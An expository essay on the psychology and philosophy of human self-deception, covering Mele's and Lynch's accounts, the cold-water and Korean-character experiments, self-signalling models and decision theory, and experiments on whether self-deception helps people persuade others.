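Trope and Liberman's theory has two thresholds, because people can also keep looking for evidence. Suppose the chocolate lover can settle the question by giving up chocolate for a month, which is a loss of 0.4 to her. Accepting straight away that chocolate is harmless to her has a lower expected loss than the test only if her credence is above 0.6, and rejecting the claim does only if her credence is below 0.1. In between, she should do the test. She needs to be 60% confident to conclude that chocolate is harmless to her, but 90% confident to conclude that it is not. A test that involved a loss of more than 0.8 would never be worth doing.

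This is a rational policy for deciding what to eat, and it is also rational to stop investigating when more evidence isn't worth the trouble. But the consequences of her choice have no bearing on whether chocolate causes headaches, so they should not change her credence. If her credence that chocolate is harmless is 0.3 and no test is available, the chocolate lover can sensibly say that chocolate is probably the cause and that she will eat it anyway. If she concludes instead that chocolate is probably harmless, her threshold for acting has distorted her belief.

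The mistake would show when she used the belief for another purpose. Suppose the friend, whose headaches come on in the same way, asks her for advice. The chocolate lover should say that chocolate is probably the cause for both of them. If she says chocolate is probably fine, she is giving her friend a conclusion that suits her own stakes, although her friend's stakes are different.

Lynch objects that the theory may not be about belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A driver on a remote road may assume that another car is coming round each blind bend, while thinking this quite unlikely. Lynch's own example is Frank, an engineer who must decide whether a plane is fit to fly. Frank demands strong evidence before he says yes, because people could die if he is wrong. He may only be assuming that the plane isn't ready, without believing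 it. Even if he does believe it, and is wrong, he is being overcautious rather than deceiving himself.

This objection works against the bare formula, but Mele also explains how the consequences of a mistake could affect belief. In his view, someone who fears one mistake more than the other may look mainly for evidence against the conclusion they fear reaching wrongly, notice that evidence more readily, and read neutral information as supporting the opposite conclusion. They need not think this is a good way to avoid the mistake. If the chocolate lover looks only for flaws in the case against chocolate, her credence may rise from 0.3 to 0.7 without her deciding to lower her standards.

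### Why only some wishes bias belief

Bermúdez argues that deflationists can't explain why self-deception is selective, since the unmotivated biases they start from affect people whatever the subject. He imagines two people who believe the same thing, want it to be true equally strongly, and meet the same evidence against it. One changes her mind and the other refuses to. He concludes that they must differ in some other way, and suggests that only the second intends to make himself keep the belief.

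Mele replies, as critics do to Talbott, that the intention would itself need explaining. He adds that whatever explains it might explain the bias directly. In his example, Don had plenty of other work to do before he submitted his article, so he may have wanted it to be ready just as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong. But he did not persuade himself that it was ready, and spent another week looking for objections and clarifying his prose. Perhaps he was very averse to submitting an article that wasn't ready, and cared much less about wrongly blaming the referees.

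The harm each error would cause explains Talbott's driver in the same way. If wrongly trusting the brakes would be a thousand times as bad as wrongly doubting them, she should not trust them until she is 99.9% confident that they work. Mele does not claim to have a complete answer, since he has not said which conditions are enough to produce a biased belief. Bermúdez's appeal to intention does not identify them either, because people can intend to believe something and fail.

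The caffeine experiments are harder for the theory to explain. A woman who wrongly dismisses the article risks a serious disease, whereas one who wrongly believes it gives up coffee needlessly. If people were guided by those harms, heavy coffee drinkers should have been the readiest to believe the warning, and the more frightening version should have convinced them more. Instead, they were less ready to believe it, and the more frightening version convinced them less. Lynch similarly says that one can often find serious harms on both sides, so the theory needs evidence about which harms people actually have in mind.

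Friedrich would probably answer that psychological discomfort is also a harm, and that people feel it immediately. But Lynch points out that believing bad news is distressing whether the news is true or false, so avoiding the distress does not help people avoid error. If rejecting the claim brings a distress of D in either case, accepting it does less expected harm when c > (A − D) / (A + B). For the chocolate lover, a distress of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0, so she would accept that chocolate was harmless on almost no evidence. People rarely go that far, and Kunda's theory suggests that this is because they would also need a justification they could take seriously.

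### Beliefs nobody would want

A jealous husband who believes that his wife is having an affair seems to be a counterexample to the whole approach, because he wants her to be faithful, and that desire should bias him towards believing that she is.

The husband may fear wrongly trusting his wife more than wrongly suspecting her, because if he wrongly trusts her, he will do nothing to protect the marriage from a rival. Suppose the first mistake would be four times as bad for him as the second. He then has the same threshold as the chocolate lover, 0.2, but for a conclusion he dreads. Mele cites psychologists who interpret jealousy as a mechanism for maintaining close relationships, which fits this explanation. A strong desire to keep his wife could then make him believe that he is losing her.

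In a commentary on Mele's article, the psychologist Tim Dalgleish argues that emotions can bias people directly, without any desire. He cites research in which anxious people thought misfortunes such as a fire at home were more likely to happen to them than to others, while people who were not anxious thought the risk was the same for everyone. The anxious people presumably did not want to be in more danger. Anxiety made threatening information come to mind more easily, and Dalgleish thinks jealousy similarly leads a husband to notice and collect signs of an affair.

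Mele regards the two explanations as compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If the husband has already decided to leave the marriage, he has much less to lose by wrongly trusting his wife. His suspicions should then fade if they depended on what he had to lose, but if they came from jealousy, they might persist for as long as he was jealous.

Whichever explanation is right, a low threshold does not justify his belief. With a credence of 0.3 that his wife is having an affair, he might reasonably ask her where she has been while still thinking that she is probably faithful. His mistake is to conclude that she is probably having an affair.

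### Searching on purpose without meaning to deceive oneself

Talbott doubts that blind processes produce self-deception, because self-deceivers can be so resourceful. People committed to a doctrine quote selectively, reinterpret awkward facts and, above all, find ways to avoid concluding that they believe it only because they want to. He takes this as a sign that they are biasing their thinking intentionally.

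Lynch tries to explain the resourcefulness without that intention. One of his examples is the real case of Sharon Collins, whom an Irish court sentenced in 2008 to six years in prison for conspiring to murder her wealthy partner, PJ Howard, and his two sons. The evidence included detailed emails between Collins and the man she had hired, a record of a money transfer and traces of the poison ricin. Howard refused to believe it. He urged the public prosecutor not to charge her, defended her in court, and spent a large sum on private investigators to verify her story that someone had framed her.

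Lynch thinks that people like Howard act intentionally, and that they intend to find something wrong with the unwelcome evidence. Searching is intentional, since anyone who searches for a key intends to find it. Howard cared about whether Collins was innocent, and evidence that she was would have been a great relief, so he didn't need a further aim of changing his own beliefs. Lynch also finds this account more psychologically plausible, because someone who may be seriously ill worries far more about the illness than about the distress of believing they have it.

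On this account, a person's bias consists of looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence and neglecting to look equally hard for flaws in welcome evidence. They know they are scrutinizing the unwelcome evidence, but there is nothing suspicious about looking for flaws. They may not notice the neglect, because it is an oversight. The dynamic puzzle does not arise, because nobody is carrying out a plan that they would have to hide from themselves. We can still blame self-deceivers, as we blame people for other kinds of negligence.

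Lynch claims that a one-sided search explains most of Mele's routes too. Don looks for a reason to think the referees were wrong, and Sid looks for a reason to think Roz's refusal isn't really a refusal. Someone who searches a drawer for one object barely notices the others, which may be why welcome evidence seems so vivid. The account could also explain what impressed Talbott, because the suggestion that I believe something only because I want to is also unwelcome evidence, and I can look for flaws in it too.

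Lynch's view is closer to Mele's than it may seem, since Beth chooses which photographs to look at. They differ mainly over how the desire works. Mele thinks it can simply make some evidence more noticeable, while Lynch thinks it gives the person a reason to go looking. The caffeine replication, on which Lynch relies, does not settle this. The experimenters asked all the women to list strengths and weaknesses, so all of them had a reason to search. The coffee drinkers may have searched harder for flaws in the threatening reports, or they may just have noticed those flaws more readily. Lynch grants that people sometimes seize on welcome considerations automatically, much as they can flick through television channels without thinking.

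Lynch thinks that noticing the one-sidedness could undermine the belief, but need not. Howard could have admitted that he had looked only for evidence of Collins's innocence. He still wouldn't have known what he would have found if he had examined her story as critically as the prosecution's, so he would have had no specific reason to stop believing her story.

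## Actions chosen for the good news they bring

People can produce evidence about themselves as well as misread it. Someone who worries about their drinking may wait until noon for the first drink, partly because drinking earlier would be a bad sign. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, call an act self-signalling if a person does it to get good news about their disposition or prospects, even though the act doesn't improve either. Self-signalling can lead to self-deception if the person then takes the act as evidence without allowing for why they did it.

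### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. According to a Stanford University News Service report on a later colloquium about self-deception, the students thought the study was about rapid changes in temperature and heart rate after exercise. They then heard a lecture about two types of heart, one of which led to a shorter, less healthy life, and saw charts of how long people with each type lived. Half heard that people with the better heart can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard the opposite. All then exercised for about a minute and repeated the cold-water test.

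Most students' tolerance for cold water shifted in the direction they had heard was healthy. Exercise and practice can't explain the shift, because the two groups had done the same things and differed only in what they had heard. Changing how long they kept an arm in the water also couldn't have improved anyone's heart.

Most of the students denied having tried to influence the result. The minority who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis, and *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes them as pessimistic about their hearts. The deniers could take the test at face value and conclude that they were probably healthy. Tversky later said that people could reach that conclusion only by denying to themselves that they had tried to influence the result.

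The students' expectations might also explain the shift. Most young people presumably expect to have a healthy heart. A student who heard that healthy people bear the cold for longer would therefore have expected to do so too, and expectations can change how much something hurts. In that case, the students who denied trying were telling the truth. This can't explain the students who admitted trying, but they were the minority.

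In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky had 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under the first theory, students who voted could imagine that they were inducing like-minded people to vote too. Under the second, a student's own vote was no sign of how the election would go. Students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories.

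Tversky and Quattrone later compared such behaviour to that of Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save. Good works could not change God's choice, but they could be a sign of it. Tversky and Quattrone thought a Calvinist might even have a stronger motive to do good than a Catholic, because one sinful deed would show that he was not among the chosen, whereas a Catholic could make up for it or confess.

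### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person would ever act for the sake of such signs. Suppose a student has heard that people with healthy hearts bear the cold for longer after exercise, and she is 50% confident that her heart is healthy. Without any special effort, tolerance rises in 80% of people with a healthy heart and 20% of people with an unhealthy one. If she treats her time in the water as an ordinary test result, holding on for longer will raise her confidence to 80%, and stopping at the same point as before will lower it to 20%. She values a healthy heart at 100 and the extra pain of holding on at −1.

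Evidential decision theory values an act by what it indicates. It weights each possible outcome by how probable that outcome is given that the person performs the act:

- holding on: 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 79
- stopping: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Causal decision theory values an act by what it brings about. Since nothing she does now will change her heart, the probability that it is healthy is 0.5 in both calculations:

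- holding on: 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49
- stopping: 0.5 × 100 = 50

So she should hold on according to evidential theory, but stop according to causal theory. The philosopher David Lewis thought that cases with this structure, called Newcomb problems, show that evidential theory is wrong. He objected that following it means adopting "an irrational policy of managing the news" about things one can't control. Gallow draws a similar contrast in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. On the causal theory you should do your best to improve the world, while on the evidential theory you should give yourself good news about it.

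The philosopher Kent Bach gave a real-life example at the Stanford colloquium. Researchers had just reported that bald men had more heart disease, perhaps because male hormones cause both. Bach thought some men who had never minded being bald might now start using a hair-growth treatment. If hormones are the common cause, regrowing hair would not help a man's heart, and a man who remembered using the treatment would have no reason to take his new hair as good news about his heart.

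Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organised the colloquium, did not think the students in the cold-water experiment were irrational or self-deceived. In his view, wanting evidence today that one will be saved is a second form of rationality, which may be as valid as planning for the future, especially when people can't know what will cause the outcome. This might justify wanting to know the result of the test, but not tampering with it. The student who holds on longer because of the lecture learns less about her heart than if she had stopped when she naturally wanted to.

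### The tickle defence

Some philosophers defend evidential theory by arguing that a person who knows their own mind would learn nothing new from the act. Ellery Eells developed this "tickle" defence, which is named for the idea that a person can feel whatever inclines them to act, such as an urge to smoke, before they act.

In the cold-water case, the student's heart is supposed to affect how much the water hurts. Suppose she notices that the pain becomes unbearable just as soon as it did before she exercised. That is bad news, and her credence that her heart is healthy should fall to 0.2 straight away. She learns nothing more from whether she then holds on through the pain for another ten seconds, because people with either type of heart can do that. Under evidential theory, holding on is now worth 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19 and stopping is worth 20, so she should stop according to both evidential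 and causal theory.

This may also explain why the students who admitted trying were pessimistic. A student who knew only that anyone could have got her result by trying should have ignored it and kept her estimate at 0.5. But if she noticed that she had to try because the water hurt as much as before, she had reason to lower her estimate.

The defence depends on self-knowledge. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's condition that the decision maker "monitors" the relevant parts of their deliberation, for example by knowing what they believe and desire. If the deniers in the cold-water experiment were sincere and really had tried to change their results, they did not meet this condition. They thought they had stopped when the pain became too much, so they took their time in the water as evidence about their hearts. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger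 uses models of how deliberation unfolds to defend the idea that sophisticated decision makers can break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting. He calls his proposal modest, and it concerns rational deliberators, so it would not help someone who has a motive to avoid noticing why they are acting.

Even when people fully know their motives, their actions can still give them new evidence. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Each might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and if one slips, the other probably will too. Slips do not come from a prisoner's beliefs and desires, so he can't predict a slip from knowing them. His action therefore remains evidence of what the other does, and evidential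 theory still gives the wrong answer. An involuntary flinch in the cold water could similarly give a student evidence about her heart that she could not have got from knowing her motives.

### How people avoid noticing that they tried

Most students were probably unsure whether they had tried. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman propose in *Effort denial in self-deception* that people in this position believe partly that they chose their action freely and partly that something outside their conscious control caused it. Because they are uncertain how much each contributed, they can give more weight to whichever explanation suits them.

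If the student is certain that she did not try, a rise in tolerance is four times as probable with a healthy heart as with an unhealthy one, a likelihood ratio of 4. If she is certain that she tried, and anyone who tries can succeed, the ratio is 1. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she tried, the probability of a rise is 0.9 with a healthy heart and 0.6 with an unhealthy one, so the ratio is 1.5 and her credence that her heart is healthy should go from 0.5 to 0.6. If she persuades herself that there is only a 20% chance that she tried, it goes to 0.7. She can therefore get good news without being certain that she did not try.

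In the first experiment Fernbach and colleagues report, women changed how much pain they tolerated to provide good evidence about the future quality of their skin, but their judgments of their own effort suggested that they had not done this. The experiment nearly replicates the cold-water experiment, with a different trait at stake. In both, people changed their behaviour and denied doing so.

A person can shift the explanation only if the situation leaves it open. Steven Sloman and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010). They told participants to track a dot as quickly as they could. Some participants heard that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. The experimenters also varied whether the feedback on performance was vague or precise. They found self-deception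 only when the feedback was vague.

Sloman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between intervening and observing. Someone who sees a barometer needle move to "fair" has reason to expect good weather, but someone who pushes it there does not. Self-deceivers intervene and then interpret what they did as an observation. People's sense of how much they can endure is vague enough to allow this. The result is also some evidence that the participants were not merely acting on an expectation of being clever, since they would presumably have had that expectation whether the feedback was vague or precise.

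### The self-signalling model

The decision-theory essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes hypothetical agents that could never use the tickle defence. One module of such an agent models the world but has no information about the agent's goals. Another module uses that model and the goals to choose an action. The first module has no access to the second one's calculations, so the agent can't learn what it wants by introspection.

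Prelec and Bodner assume that people are in much the same position with respect to traits such as willpower, generosity or a tendency to alcoholism. The trait influences what a person chooses, but the person can't discover how strong it is just by imagining the choice. In their model, people choose the option with the highest total utility:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

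Outcome utility is what the person gets from the option itself. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain of what choosing it reveals about them, and λ (lambda) is how much weight this has. If θ is the unknown strength of the trait and x is the option, then

diagnostic utility = Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)]

Here f(θ) is the probability the person gave each strength of the trait before choosing, f(θ | x) is the probability they give it after choosing x, and V(θ) is how good they would feel if they learned for certain that their trait had that strength.

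Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that he is generous, and that being sure he is generous would be worth 10 to him, while being sure he isn't would be worth 0. If giving a coin to charity raised his estimate to 70%, the gift would have a diagnostic utility of 2. But he would then have a reason to give the coin even if he cared nothing for the poor, and so would anyone else who wanted to feel generous. If he realised this, he would learn almost nothing about his generosity from a small donation.

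Prelec and Bodner's model shows that the obvious objection, that good news is worthless if one acted to get it, is only partly true. Their example is Tom, who is tempted by a casual sexual encounter but doesn't want to be the kind of person who enjoys them. The temptation is the sum of his lasting inclination and the chemistry on this occasion, each of which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If he didn't care about the news, he would give in whenever the temptation exceeded the risks and other drawbacks of the encounter.

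Suppose those costs are 2/3, λ is 1, and the value to Tom of finding out his inclination is 1 minus that inclination. Without self-signalling, he would give in on 78% of such occasions. With it, he gives in only when the temptation exceeds the costs plus the bad news that giving in would bring. If he is fully aware of his motive, this threshold is 1. With that threshold, people who resist have an average inclination of 1/3 and people who give in have an average of 2/3, so the bad news is worth 1/3. Adding this to the costs of 2/3 gives the threshold of 1. Tom now gives in on half of such occasions. He knows that he resists partly to think well of himself, but resisting is still good news, because a more strongly tempted man would have given in anyway.

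If Tom were unaware of this motive, he would think he resisted because the temptation was below 2/3, when he now resists temptations up to about 1.02. He would therefore estimate his inclination at 0.22 on average, although the true average for someone who acts as he does is 0.34. The difference is the part of his good opinion of himself that comes from not knowing why he acted.

The model resembles evidential decision theory, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing the two. In their model, Tom's actual temptation directly affects his outcome utility, even though he can't introspect it. The evidential formula leaves out what he really wants or believes and uses only his conscious estimate. The difference matters because Tom could learn nothing about his inclination from his act if the inclination didn't influence it.

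### When a flattering statement convinces nobody

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend the model from traits to beliefs. They describe a doctoral student with little to show for about six years of work, who told her friends over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one of them said with a smile that she would never finish it, she threw her drink over him. She may have been convinced that she would finish, or she may have known that her prospects were poor but felt she had to say otherwise.

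To describe both possibilities, they distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does and says, but the person largely can't observe it through introspection. Stated belief is what the person says. Experienced belief is what the person infers from having said it, and it determines how they feel afterwards. A person attempts self-deception by stating something that doesn't match their deep belief, and succeeds if their experienced belief comes to match the statement.

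Whether the attempt succeeds depends on how the student interprets her own words. If she takes them at face value, she ignores her wish for good news and reasons that she would not have said them if she did not believe them. If she is fully aware of that wish, she allows for it and gets much less comfort from what she says.

A fully aware person may still make such statements, because she discounts good news more than bad. "I will finish on schedule" may not convince the student, since she would say it in any case. But she has no ulterior motive for saying "I will not finish on schedule", so she would believe it if she said it. She therefore keeps making the optimistic statement, because it leaves the question open. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this to a regime where everyone has to profess the official belief, so public conformity is poor evidence of what anyone thinks.

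### The Korean-character experiment

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ran an experiment with 85 Princeton University students who knew no Korean. In the first phase, the students classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". They earned two cents for each answer that matched the majority answer of an earlier group, but they never found out which answers matched. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

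In the second phase, they saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and then they classified it as before. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. The top three students also earned a $40 bonus. In one group the bonus depended on how accurately they classified the characters, and in the other on how accurately they guessed.

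Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks female. Calling it male won't make her guess correct, because the earlier group has already settled the answer. It can only let her feel she guessed well, and she will probably lose the two cents for the classification.

Let a be what a correct guess is worth to her, c what a correct classification is worth, and p the probability that her deep belief gives to the character's being male. With a simplifying assumption that the two possible answers are equally informative, she calls it male if

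c × (p − (1 − p)) + λ × a × (credence in "male" after saying "male" − credence in "male" after saying "female") > 0

The first term is what she expects to gain or lose in money by saying "male", and the second is the good news about her guess. Now take the extreme case, in which she deeply believes that the character is female, so p = 0, but would confirm her guess whatever she saw. If she is fully aware of this, saying "male" tells her nothing, and her credence stays at 0.5. Saying "female" would prove to her that her guess was wrong, so her credence would fall to 0. The condition becomes −c + 0.5 × λ × a > 0, or

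λ > 2c/a

If a correct guess is worth ten times as much to her as a correct classification, she will always confirm her guess as long as λ is above 0.2, even though she gets no reassurance from it.

This slightly overstates how easily it can happen, because the simplifying assumption fails in the extreme case. A student who said "female" would learn that her guess was wrong, but she would also feel sure of her classification, which is good news too. Including that good news raises the threshold to 2c/(a − c), or about 0.22 in the same example. The student must also care more about guessing correctly than about classifying correctly, or no value of λ will be high enough.

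Mijović-Prelec and Prelec sorted the answers into four patterns:

| Pattern | What the student did | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Gave the same answer all three times | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Self-deceptive | Changed the classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Inconsistent | Changed the classification although the guess had agreed with it | 11.7% | 8.6% |
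| Honest | Kept the classification and contradicted the guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |

People who find a task difficult sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and the inconsistent pattern shows roughly how often this happens. The self-deceptive pattern was more common than the inconsistent one by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and by 14.8 points when it was for guessing. Students with the guessing bonus changed their first classification to match their guess 49% of the time when the two disagreed, and changed it 16% of the time when the two agreed.

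Of the students with the guessing bonus, 73% individually showed a statistically significant bias towards confirming their guesses, compared with 53% of those with the classifying bonus. The 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2%, but fell to 62.8% in the second. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call this costly self-deception. But at two cents an answer, the drop in accuracy cost each of these students only about seven cents, apart from any effect on their chance of the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that people would deceive themselves this way if it cost them a lot of money.

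The bonus for guessing made confirmation more common, as the model predicts, but a misunderstanding could have the same effect. If some students thought that a guess counted as correct whenever their own classification agreed with it, they would have confirmed their guesses to win $40, without deceiving themselves.

### Who felt better

The confidence ratings are the best evidence for two kinds of self-deception. A guess made before the character appears contains no information about it, so agreeing with the guess should not make anyone more confident. Yet overall, students' confidence rose from the first phase to the second when they confirmed a guess and fell when they contradicted one.

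The effect depended on how often students confirmed their guesses. Students with no significant bias confirmed 53% of their guesses, those with a moderate bias 63%, and those with a strong bias 76%. The moderate group became more confident after confirming a guess. The strongly biased group did not, but they became somewhat less confident after contradicting one. Confidence rose most for students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses.

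Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that the moderate group believed their answers, whereas the strongly biased group had some idea of what they were doing. A student who knows she was guessing at random can perhaps believe that she was right 63% of the time, but she is unlikely to believe 76%. She may keep confirming her guesses because an honest score of about half would rule out the bonus. The strongly biased students also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly, which suggests that they were suppressing the evidence rather than taking a second, biased look at it.

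This interpretation fits the model well, but it is only an inference. The experimenters did not measure awareness, and the three groups' average confidence ratings of 3.08, 3.32 and 2.92 did not differ significantly. Students could also have answered quickly because they had stopped looking carefully in the second phase and pressed the same key twice.

### Did the deniers know that they were trying?

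Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers in the cold-water experiment consciously believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, but unconsciously believed they had.

Mele replies that the second belief explains nothing. The students wanted a healthy heart and believed that a shift in tolerance would be a sign of one. That desire and belief could have been enough to make them shift their tolerance, without their believing at any level that they were shifting it. He compares them with Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents to love her but thinks she simply wants to be a lawyer. She is wrong about her motive, and we need not suppose that she also has a correct, unconscious belief about it.

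Mele also adopts Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion about why the students didn't notice that they were trying. Most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so the students could reason that the shift must have been involuntary. He adds that their wish for a good result may have kept this thought in mind and drawn their attention away from signs that they were trying, such as how intense the pain was.

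Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think this requires too much of motivation, which must now create evidence as well as bias how people interpret it. They argue that for a student's tolerance to shift, something in her must register the difference between how long she would naturally have lasted and how long she actually holds on. They also think a mere bias can't explain failed self-deception, as in the students who tried to influence the test and were pessimistic anyway, because a bias that doesn't change a person's beliefs isn't a bias.

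Their first argument is too weak to support their conclusion. To last longer, a student only has to feel the urge to pull her arm out and delay acting on it. Something in her must respond to the pain, but she need not estimate when she would otherwise have stopped, let alone believe that she is cheating. The second argument is also weak, because a desire can affect what people do without affecting what they believe, which fairly describes the students who admitted trying.

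Better evidence comes from a patient who seemed unaware of things on his left after a stroke. When a target appeared there, he said there was none, but he answered much faster than when there really was no target, and about as fast as when he detected one on his right. He had apparently noticed the target and stopped searching. This is good evidence that a person can register something and deny it in the same response. But he had a brain injury, and his speed doesn't show that he had a motive for the denial.

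A bet would be harder to interpret here than in Ellen's case. Suppose the experimenters had offered the deniers an even-money bet on the results of a proper heart examination. Betting on a bad heart would have been bad news, so a student might have bet on a good one even if her deep belief was that she had cheated. The bet would show what she believed only if the stakes were large enough to matter more to her than avoiding the bad news.

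Tversky later described self-deception in a way closer to Mele's. At the Stanford colloquium, he compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't pass all the essential information to the production department. He thought self-deception was more like a failure to transmit information than a direct contradiction between two beliefs.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that if the mind does withhold information from itself in this way, the reason may be that it helps people persist. One good day's work on a dissertation hardly changes the chance of finishing it, so a person who has to keep going for years needs some reward along the way and has to supply it themselves. If they could reward themselves for good intentions, they could feel successful without doing any work. A mind that judges itself only by what it does, as an outside observer would, is harder to fool this way,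 though it can still be fooled by actions and statements that it produces for its own benefit.

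## Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

Jeff, the candidate who attacks his opponent's school policies, could use the same words whether or not he believes them. The biologist Robert Trivers thought that he would still be more convincing if he did, and that people evolved to deceive themselves for this reason. He proposed the idea in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, and later developed it with the psychologist William von Hippel. The argument of von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, runs roughly as follows:

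1. People can gain by deceiving others, and they lose when others deceive them. So as people evolved to deceive, they also evolved to spot deception.
2. People who lie knowingly may give themselves away, for example by seeming nervous.
3. Lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story.
4. Other people punish a liar more harshly than someone who made a sincere mistake.
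5. People who believe their own falsehood avoid these problems, so they deceive others more successfully.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves seem more confident than they should, which helps them socially even when they aren't defending a particular claim. But deceiving himself also leaves Jeff with a false belief about schools, which will mislead him if he wins and has to run them.

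At the time, hardly anyone had tested the theory. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec called it almost entirely speculative but still interesting in *Protesting too much*. Economists have since tested whether people become more confident when they expect to have to persuade someone, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive.

### Paying people to impress an employer

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published two such experiments in 2019 and summarise their work in *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). In the main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The others heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in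 the top two.

Those who expected an interview put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. Since half of people are in the top two, both averages should have been 50%. The prospect of persuading someone therefore raised average overconfidence from 7.8 to 12 percentage points.

This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if one leaves out a single person in the comparison group, who gave a chance of 5%. But leaving that person out only reduces the difference from 4.2 points to about 3.8. Schwardmann and van der Weele also point out that the low estimate was realistic, since the person had not made the top two, and that their theory predicts fewer such realistic estimates among people who expect an interview. Their follow-up experiment with 400 people is more convincing. The averages were 60.8% and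 54.4%, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

People had no obvious reason to exaggerate on purpose, though they may have done so. Nobody they had to persuade would see their estimates, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize. Each person stated the chance of winning at which they would find a lottery just as attractive as a bet on being in the top two. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the one they had stated, they got a lottery with that chance of winning, and if it was lower, they got the bet.

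But the penalty for exaggerating was tiny. If every probability was equally likely to come up, someone who overstated their chance by d lost d²/2 × €3 on average, or about a quarter of a cent for an exaggeration of 4.2 percentage points. So even with the payment, people may already have been practising what they would say in the interview. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether people wanted to appear consistent to the experimenters, and found no evidence that they did.

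### Whether confidence persuades

Confident people may be persuasive because they are also good-looking or outgoing. To isolate the effect of confidence, Schwardmann and van der Weele had to vary it randomly.

Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two virtual urns. Contestants in the top two saw a ball from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and everyone else saw one from an urn with the numbers reversed. Contestants in the top two were therefore three times as likely as the others to see a black ball. A contestant who started out 62% confident of being in the top two should have gone up to 83% after a black ball and down to 35% after a red one. But a quarter of the balls in each urn were misleading, so some contestants went into their interviews more confident than others with the same result purely by luck. They couldn't tell the employers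 which ball they had seen, because each said only one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two as a percentage. The employers could also win money by judging accurately.

Each extra percentage point of confidence raised an employer's estimate of the contestant's chance by 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57. If self-deceptive confidence has the same effect, the 4.2 points that people gained by expecting an interview would have raised an employer's estimate by about 1.3 points.

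Private confidence had almost as large an effect, 0.29 points, among contestants who stated the same percentage. This is the experiment's best evidence that sincere belief comes across in a person's manner. It isn't conclusive, because contestants chose which percentage to state, and those who chose the same one may have differed in other ways. The experiment shows that confidence persuades people, but this confidence did not come from self-deception, since contestants who saw a black ball had a good reason to be more confident.

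In a third of the sessions, employers first spent three minutes learning about signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. If liars give themselves away, real confidence should have helped contestants more with these employers. It seemed not to help at all, although the employers did give higher estimates to contestants who really were in the top two. This would be a problem for the theory, but very few contestants in those sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, so Schwardmann and van der Weele could not separate confidence from performance. They reported the result only for completeness.

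### Choosing what to check

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), which von Hippel also worked on, reports an experiment on how people become overconfident. In the online part, 600 people took a general-knowledge test. Half of them then wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, and estimated their score afterwards. The other half estimated their score before writing the essay. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Some people in each half could also check whether they had answered ten questions of their choice correctly.

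People about to write an essay chose questions they had answered correctly 79.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people about to estimate their score. The difference arose because those estimating their score wanted to be accurate and chose questions they had found hard. It makes it look as if the essay writers were seeking good news, as Betty did when she researched her candidate, but their choices were representative, since they had answered about 80% of the whole test correctly. Choosing hard questions is a sensible way to learn, because checking an answer one is already sure of is a waste, but one then has to remember that the sample was hard.

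A laboratory version with 100 students fits the theory better. The essay writers chose questions on which they had scored 11.9 points higher than on the whole test, while the others chose questions on which they had scored 4.5 points lower.

The essay writers also rated their own performance on the test higher than the others rated theirs. Online, both groups underestimated their scores, the essay writers by 0.6 questions and the others by 1.4, so the essay writers were more accurate. But they overestimated the share of people they had beaten by 23 percentage points, compared with 19 for the others. In the laboratory, the essay writers overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

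The essay writers made these estimates after finishing their essays, so they may have become more confident from arguing that they had done well, not from needing to believe it beforehand.

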